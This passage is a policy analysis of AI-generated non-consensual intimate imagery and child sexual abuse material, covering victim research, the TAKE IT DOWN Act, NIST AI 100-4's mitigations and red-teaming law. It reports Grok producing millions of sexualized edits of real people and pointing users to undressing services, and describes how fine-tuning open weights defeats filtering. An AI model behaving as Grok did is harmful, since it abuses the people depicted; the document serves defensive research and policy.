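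The adult victims identified differ by source. Han and colleagues, as summarized by Indicator, studied what was then the largest site for sexual deepfakes. In November 2023 it hosted 43,000 videos with 1.5 billion total views, and the researchers identified 3,803 people in them, mostly celebrities. For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) read the text of 1,000 opening posts on an anonymous forum where users request sexual images. They classed 86% as requests for synthetic NCII. Most seemed to be about private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Studies of public video sites alone would miss most of these people.

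NIST's sources on psychological harm provide weaker evidence about AI-generated imagery. The two academic studies, by Karasavva and colleagues and by Said and colleagues, cover NCII in general and predate the rapid growth of undressing services in 2023. Karasavva and colleagues also looked for predictors of who shares intimate images without consent, which concerns perpetrators more than effects on victims.

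There are good reasons to expect similar harm from synthetic images. Other people may believe an image is real, and it can humiliate the victim even if they don't. The harms may differ, though, since a real image often involves betrayal by a partner, whereas a stranger can make a fake one from any photograph. In a survey of British teenagers by the nonprofit Internet Matters, which Indicator also summarizes, 55% thought a deepfake nude would be worse than a real one. One 16-year-old explained that she would at least have chosen to let someone take the real image. Most of the teenagers were presumably not speaking from experience, so the survey is evidence of what they fear.

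Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research in which victims of synthetic NCII, who are disproportionately women, describe distress, humiliation, harassment and stalking. This research supports the profile's claims about women and about mental health in general. The evidence for its more specific claims, about sexual minorities, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts, still comes mainly from research on real images or on online abuse more broadly.

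### Grok and the mainstream products

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so researchers could count the images instead of relying on website visits.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* estimated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Neither figure is a count of NCII or CSAM. The Center included images of people in swimwear and underwear and did not establish who had consented. Even if only a small fraction of the images were NCII, one mainstream product would have produced tens of thousands of abusive images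 in under two weeks.

X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and its Information Commissioner's Office opened parallel investigations, which ISD called "a positive starting point". California's attorney general also opened one. An act that became law in April 2026 made it a crime in Britain to supply undressing tools.

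The restrictions on images did not address Grok's referrals to undressing services. Patane found posts in which users asked Grok which app had made an altered picture, and Grok replied with the names of such services and links to them. Most of the other chatbots that ISD tested refused to give information about these tools.

The Grok case also shows that the problem extends beyond the specialized businesses the profile focuses on. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot might follow NIST's advice, unlike the operator of an undressing service. The suggestions to prevent NCII and filter output (GV-1.4-001 and MG-3.2-005) apply directly to a product like Grok.

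### The Take It Down Act and displacement

Before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, victims in the United States depended largely on platforms' own rules to get synthetic NCII removed. In a 2024 experiment that Indicator summarizes, researchers posted AI-generated nudes of invented people on X and reported them. Within a day, X had removed the images reported as copyright violations, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

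The act's removal procedure is similar to the one for copyright. Platforms that mainly host users' content must give victims a clear way to request removal, meet the 48-hour deadline, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. The criminal provisions took effect a year before these duties did, with sentences of up to two years for publishing images of adults and three for images of minors. Most of these provisions probably do not cover a service that returns an image privately to the customer who ordered it.

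Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether the act reduced the sharing of synthetic NCII. The House passed the act on April 28, 2025, and a week later the site that Han and colleagues had studied closed after losing a service provider. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the closure. Because the two events were so close together, the researchers treated them as a single intervention and measured weekly activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025.

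They needed an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. For each section of a forum that was devoted to synthetic NCII, they built a "synthetic control" from sections of the same forum with other kinds of pornography. The estimated effect in week *t* is

*Y*₁ₜ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼₜ

where *Y*₁ₜ is activity in the section of interest, *Y*ⱼₜ is activity in comparison section *j*, and the weights *w*ⱼ are zero or more and add up to one. The researchers chose weights that made the two series match as closely as possible before the intervention. They then repeated the analysis as if each comparison section had been the affected one, to see how often a gap as unusual would appear by chance.

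| Forum and measure | Average weekly gap after the intervention | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfake posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A, newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, newly active contributors of AI-generated posts | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, posts tagged as fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, posts tagged as celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |
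| Anonymous forum, posts in the request section | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The results are good evidence that activity did not fall across these forums, but weaker evidence that the intervention caused the increases. Activity on Site A began to rise in mid-March, around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act and weeks before the House vote. The anonymous forum was offline for 11 days in April and came back three days before the vote. The researchers marked the forum's p-value of 0.100 as significant because it was the lowest possible with so few comparison sections, but it does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

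AI tools were also improving throughout 2025, which would increase posts in the AI sections much more than in the comparison sections. With this method, ordinary growth in AI imagery could therefore look like an effect of the act.

The researchers attribute the increases mainly to users moving from the closed site, but they did not track individual users between sites. The closed site's size also makes this explanation doubtful. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro put its total at 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times that many posts per week. Some users probably moved, but most of the new posts must have come from elsewhere unless the closed site had become far busier near the end.

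The study also ended eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule, so it could measure the effects of a new criminal law and a site closure but not those of mandatory removal. It found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three forums, which is unsurprising because the rule did not yet apply. Enforcement may remain difficult on some of them. Site A appeared to offer no formal way to request removal and to be hosted outside the United States, while posts on the anonymous forum often disappear within days, before a request could have much effect.

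## Techniques in NIST AI 100-4 and the tests of them

NIST published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4) in November 2024, four months after the profile, which had referred to it in a footnote on deepfakes. Most of it is about ways to tell synthetic content from authentic content. It refers readers to the profile for the twelve categories of risk. Chapter 5 covers six techniques against synthetic CSAM and NCII in about seven pages.

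In chapter 6, NIST links its techniques to the AI RMF by stage of a system's life rather than by the framework's four functions. Developers would filter training data while collecting it, add watermarks and other safeguards while building the model, and gather reports of filter errors once people use the product. NIST does not match the techniques to the profile's numbered actions, so a company using both documents has to match them itself. One way to do this follows.

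| Technique | When it acts | Closest actions in the profile | What AI 100-4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Before training | MP-4.1-004, MS-2.6-002 | Removing abusive images, as well as assessing the data |
| Filtering inputs | When a user submits a prompt or picture | GV-1.4-001, MG-3.2-005 | Kinds of filter, and warning messages |
| Filtering image outputs | After generation, before the user sees the image | MG-2.2-001, MG-2.2-005, MG-3.2-005 | Reasons why filters make mistakes |
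| Hashing confirmed images | After someone has identified an abusive image | None | Shared hash databases and reports to NCMEC |
| Tracking provenance data | At generation and as the image spreads | MP-5.1-002 | Doubts about whether labels reduce harm |
| Red-teaming | During development and before release | None with the tag for abusive content | Testing for CSAM and NCII, and its legal limits |

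### Filtering training data

Developers can filter training data with classifiers, leave out websites known to host abusive images, or use only vetted pictures such as licensed stock photographs. NIST warns that every practical classifier makes errors, discarding useful data if it is strict and letting abusive images through if it is lenient. Vetted pictures are expensive, and there may not be enough of them to train a large model.

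The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, objected in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) that NIST's draft treated CSAM and NCII as if the same filter could handle both. It supported removing images a developer knows are non-consensual, but feared that a classifier used to predict consent would also remove medical, educational and consensual sexual content. It asked NIST to discuss CSAM and NCII separately. The final version still discusses them together, but NIST added that the techniques may not work equally well for both and that much adult nudity is consensual. Other commenters may have asked for the same changes.

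NIST AI 100-4 also explains the profile's claim about "clean" data, which the profile left unexplained. A model may combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from sexual pictures of adults. Child safety organizations, including Thorn, therefore recommend keeping all pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the organizations' recommendations.

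Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) were the first to test whether this would work, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They began by comparing more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images, from keyword searches to estimating age from faces. The best method found 94% of the children. At that rate, a dataset with 100 million pictures of children would still contain six million after filtering.

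The researchers then trained image models on two public datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without filtering. They could not lawfully test for CSAM. As a stand-in, they chose images of a child wearing glasses because these also require a model to combine "child" with another concept. Human raters judged whether each image showed such a child and how old the child looked.

To measure difficulty, the researchers estimated how many attempts a user would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

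1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

and the measure is the smallest *n* that brings this chance up to a chosen level. Filtering made the task harder, but a user still needed at most 12 prompts to succeed with high probability. If "high" means 95%, 12 prompts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per attempt.

Filtering had a larger effect on how old the children looked:

| Model | Average apparent age, CC3M | Average apparent age, LAION-Face |
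|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, then trained further on pictures of children | 11.3 | 9.9 |

A 15-year-old is still a child in law, so a filter that only raises the apparent age does not prevent CSAM. It might make a model less useful to some offenders, and Creţu and colleagues consider that a more realistic goal than preventing every illegal image.

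The last row of the table covers models with public weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further. After the researchers did so with pictures of children, the filtered models needed roughly as many prompts as the unfiltered ones.

Even a perfect filter might not solve this problem. The researchers simulated one by using an older version of Stable Diffusion and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Prompting alone could not get the model to draw the character. After further training on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses. This suggests that perfect filtering could protect a model that stays on a company's servers, but not one that people can download and train further. However, the test covered only one cartoon character, and childhood is a much broader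 concept.

There is less evidence on removing sexual images instead. Creţu and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that a classifier scored as highly explicit, but other researchers later showed that the model could still produce sexual content. In an earlier experiment, a team removed all pictures of people from the training data and could not prompt its model to generate people. This is effective against direct misuse, but few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

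Filtering out children also had side effects. Models trained on the filtered LAION-Face data were worse at generating playgrounds, and women in their images more often looked like paintings than photographs. On both datasets, mothers looked older. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems on LAION-Face but created new ones on CC3M. The researchers expect larger datasets to make related concepts easier to generate, but not to remove the bias in how models depict them.

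The stand-in covers only images with faces, and any bodies in them are clothed. CSAM is more complex than a child in glasses, so a model might be worse at producing it than these results suggest, but offenders may be far more persistent than the researchers were. The researchers also trained only one component of each model from scratch. As is standard practice, they kept a ready-made text encoder, the part that interprets prompts, which could retain information about children from its own training.

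### Filtering inputs and outputs

An input filter checks a user's prompt or uploaded picture before the model generates anything. The simplest filters block prompts containing listed words, and NIST notes that they work poorly on words that also have innocent meanings. Classifiers can use more of the context, but developers have to choose how confident a classifier must be before it blocks a request, and update it as abusers change their wording.

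Suppose a filter catches 95% of abusive prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of innocent ones, and one prompt in 10,000 is abusive. Out of a million prompts, it would block 95 abusive ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. A company might accept this if the only consequence is a refused request, but it could not responsibly report all those users to NCMEC without further review.

The Center for Democracy & Technology suggested showing users a message when they trigger a filter, to discourage them from continuing. NIST's draft did not mention such messages, but the final version describes them as a growing area of research that could extend from search engines to generative AI. The group also suggested asking users whether the person they want to depict has consented. It admitted that people could easily lie but thought the question might still reduce NCII. NIST did not adopt this idea in chapter 5.

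An output filter checks the finished image and can catch abuse that was not evident from the prompt. NIST found little public information about how developers train these filters or what they block, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often the filters err. A nudity classifier also cannot tell a consensual picture from NCII. A developer can avoid having to determine consent by blocking all requests to undress or sexualize real people, though some consenting adults then lose a feature. X eventually blocked Grok from making edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

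Both kinds of filter work best when a company runs the model on its own servers. Open-source image generators include input filters less often, and NIST writes that users can bypass those filters more easily. Output filters have the same weakness, because someone running a model at home controls all the software around it. The profile's suggestion to install filters (MG-3.2-005) is therefore useful for a hosted product but gives little protection once someone has downloaded the model.

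### Hashing confirmed images

Hash matching is the technique least affected by publicly available model weights. Once a confirmed image's hash is in a shared database, matching works equally well whether the image came from a commercial product or from a model on someone's laptop. However, it comes too late to stop anyone from making the image.

NIST AI 100-4 fills two gaps in the profile by describing hash databases and naming NCMEC's CyberTipline as the place to report hashes of AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC has begun adding such images to its database. In Britain, Ofcom has extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

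The final text of AI 100-4 says that hashing "will prevent all harms" of such images, "but" could reduce their impact. This must be an editing error. The NIST draft said that hashing "may not prevent the harms", which is clearly the intended meaning.

Matching can be too strict, as LAION's probably was, or too loose, as Amazon's was. Human review can correct false matches, but NIST points out that the work harms reviewers' mental health. Reviewers also cannot confidently classify some images, such as a wholly synthetic picture of someone who might be 16 or 20.

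For NCII, usually only the victim can say that an image is non-consensual. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked NIST to discuss two services, StopNCII and NCMEC's Take It Down, and how to improve them. NIST added StopNCII as an example of victims identifying their own images, but did not evaluate it or mention Take It Down in the chapter. It also called for research on relieving victims of the burden of proof.

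Hash databases also need protection. NIST warns that AI models can reconstruct images from some perceptual hashes, so a leaked database could expose victims again.

### Tracking provenance data

A developer can watermark each image its model produces or attach metadata about the image's origin. NIST suggests that these labels could deter some abusers, help a victim prove that an image is fake and help investigators distinguish synthetic images from photographs of real victims. Helping investigators in this way would address the profile's concern about diverted resources, if the labels were reliable.

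However, abusers can often remove watermarks and metadata, and those who run open models can avoid adding them. NIST also warns that someone could falsely label real CSAM as AI-generated. Investigators therefore can't treat such a label as proof that no child needs help. NIST found a lack of evidence that labels reduce the harm from synthetic CSAM or NCII.

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reached a similar conclusion in a case study from Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that develops guidelines for AI. They consider the labeling methods in NIST's draft necessary but not sufficient for synthetic CSAM, because the harm begins when someone creates the image.

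The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit that works on data protection, objected in its comment on the draft that provenance data can reveal who made a picture, where and when. It therefore asked NIST to explore privacy-enhancing technologies. It also asked NIST to coordinate with agencies working on impersonation and fraud. The forum did not discuss the techniques against CSAM and NCII individually, and no change in chapter 5 clearly results from its comment.

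### Red-teaming and the law

AI 100-4 fills a gap in the profile by suggesting that developers red-team their systems for CSAM and NCII throughout development. At a minimum, NIST suggests collecting prompts that people are known to have used to try to make such images and checking how the system responds. It adds that testers may miss new kinds of attack, that smaller companies may lack the resources for red-teaming, and that red-teaming does not fix the weaknesses it finds.

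For CSAM, meeting this minimum could be a crime. Earlier in the same chapter, NIST writes that even attempting to produce CSAM is generally illegal, and the final version adds that companies have "no legal immunity" for red-teaming. Federal law provides a defense for people with fewer than three images, but a testing program might produce hundreds and so could not safely rely on it.

Testers in the United States therefore work indirectly. One approach, which NIST also added to the final version, is to test separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content, whether it can produce photorealistic children, and whether it combines other concepts well. If it can do all three, the tester assumes that it could produce CSAM. The experiment with glasses partly supports this assumption, since the models combined "child" with another concept even after filtering. But it can't show how well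 results for glasses predict results for CSAM, and NIST calls the reliability of such tests an area of ongoing research.

Thorn relies on partners who can legally store and review CSAM, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Thorn's engineers have to wait for those partners' feedback when one of its detection models performs badly. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani that the organization would do more red-teaming if the legal risks were clearer. Anthropic said its own experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but few companies discuss their methods publicly.

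These obstacles are much smaller for NCII. Since the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not criminalize making intimate images, a company could test its safeguards with photographs of consenting adults. AI 100-4 does not mention this option, although it would be an obvious place to start.

### Proposals for reform

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who co-wrote a 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM, told Mithani that the most effective change would be a narrow federal safe harbor for red-teaming. Arkansas law has an exception for such testing, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. The Department of Justice could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute legitimate testers, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022. A later administration could withdraw the letter, so a statute would be safer.

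The main objection to a safe harbor is that offenders might pose as testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would cover only a company's employees and contractors. She has also met political resistance from people who see the proposal as a favor to big technology companies. That seems a weak reason to oppose it, since the companies would gain permission to look for a danger in their own products.

The Center for Democracy & Technology suggested in 2024 that safe harbors might be necessary for detecting and filtering CSAM too, because a developer who trains a classifier on the material may commit a crime by possessing it. NIST responded in the final version only by calling for research on how the law affects red-teaming and other preventive techniques.

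The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a US bill that Senators Cornyn and Kim introduced in 2025, addresses part of the training data problem. Cornyn wrote in a background note that many companies do not screen their training data for harmful material. Under the bill, NIST's director would lead work on a voluntary framework for finding and removing CSAM, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* adds that the bill would fund research on automated detection and protect companies that follow the guidelines in good faith.

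The bill would fill the profile's gap on removing CSAM from training data, but it would not solve the red-teaming problem, because it protects against civil liability and testers mainly fear prosecution. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that in mid-November 2026 senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defense bill. Congress could in principle add a safe harbor to that legislation, but for now a US company should assume it has no federal immunity.

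Britain went further in November 2025, when ministers announced in the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that they would be able to authorize AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models. An earlier version of the power covered only investigations of AI models made for producing CSAM. A memorandum to the UK Parliament justified the broader version on the grounds that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" without testing. The broader version also covers NCII and extreme pornography, according to a letter from the responsible minister, Hanson (2025), in *Crime and Policing Bill*.

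The bill became law on April 29, 2026, but that did not immediately protect every tester. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the testing defense as a power for ministers to permit relevant organizations to do this work, so a company needs both regulations that create the defense and an authorization that covers it. Only some of the act's provisions took effect on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government presented testing as optional for companies, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the scheme to do more.
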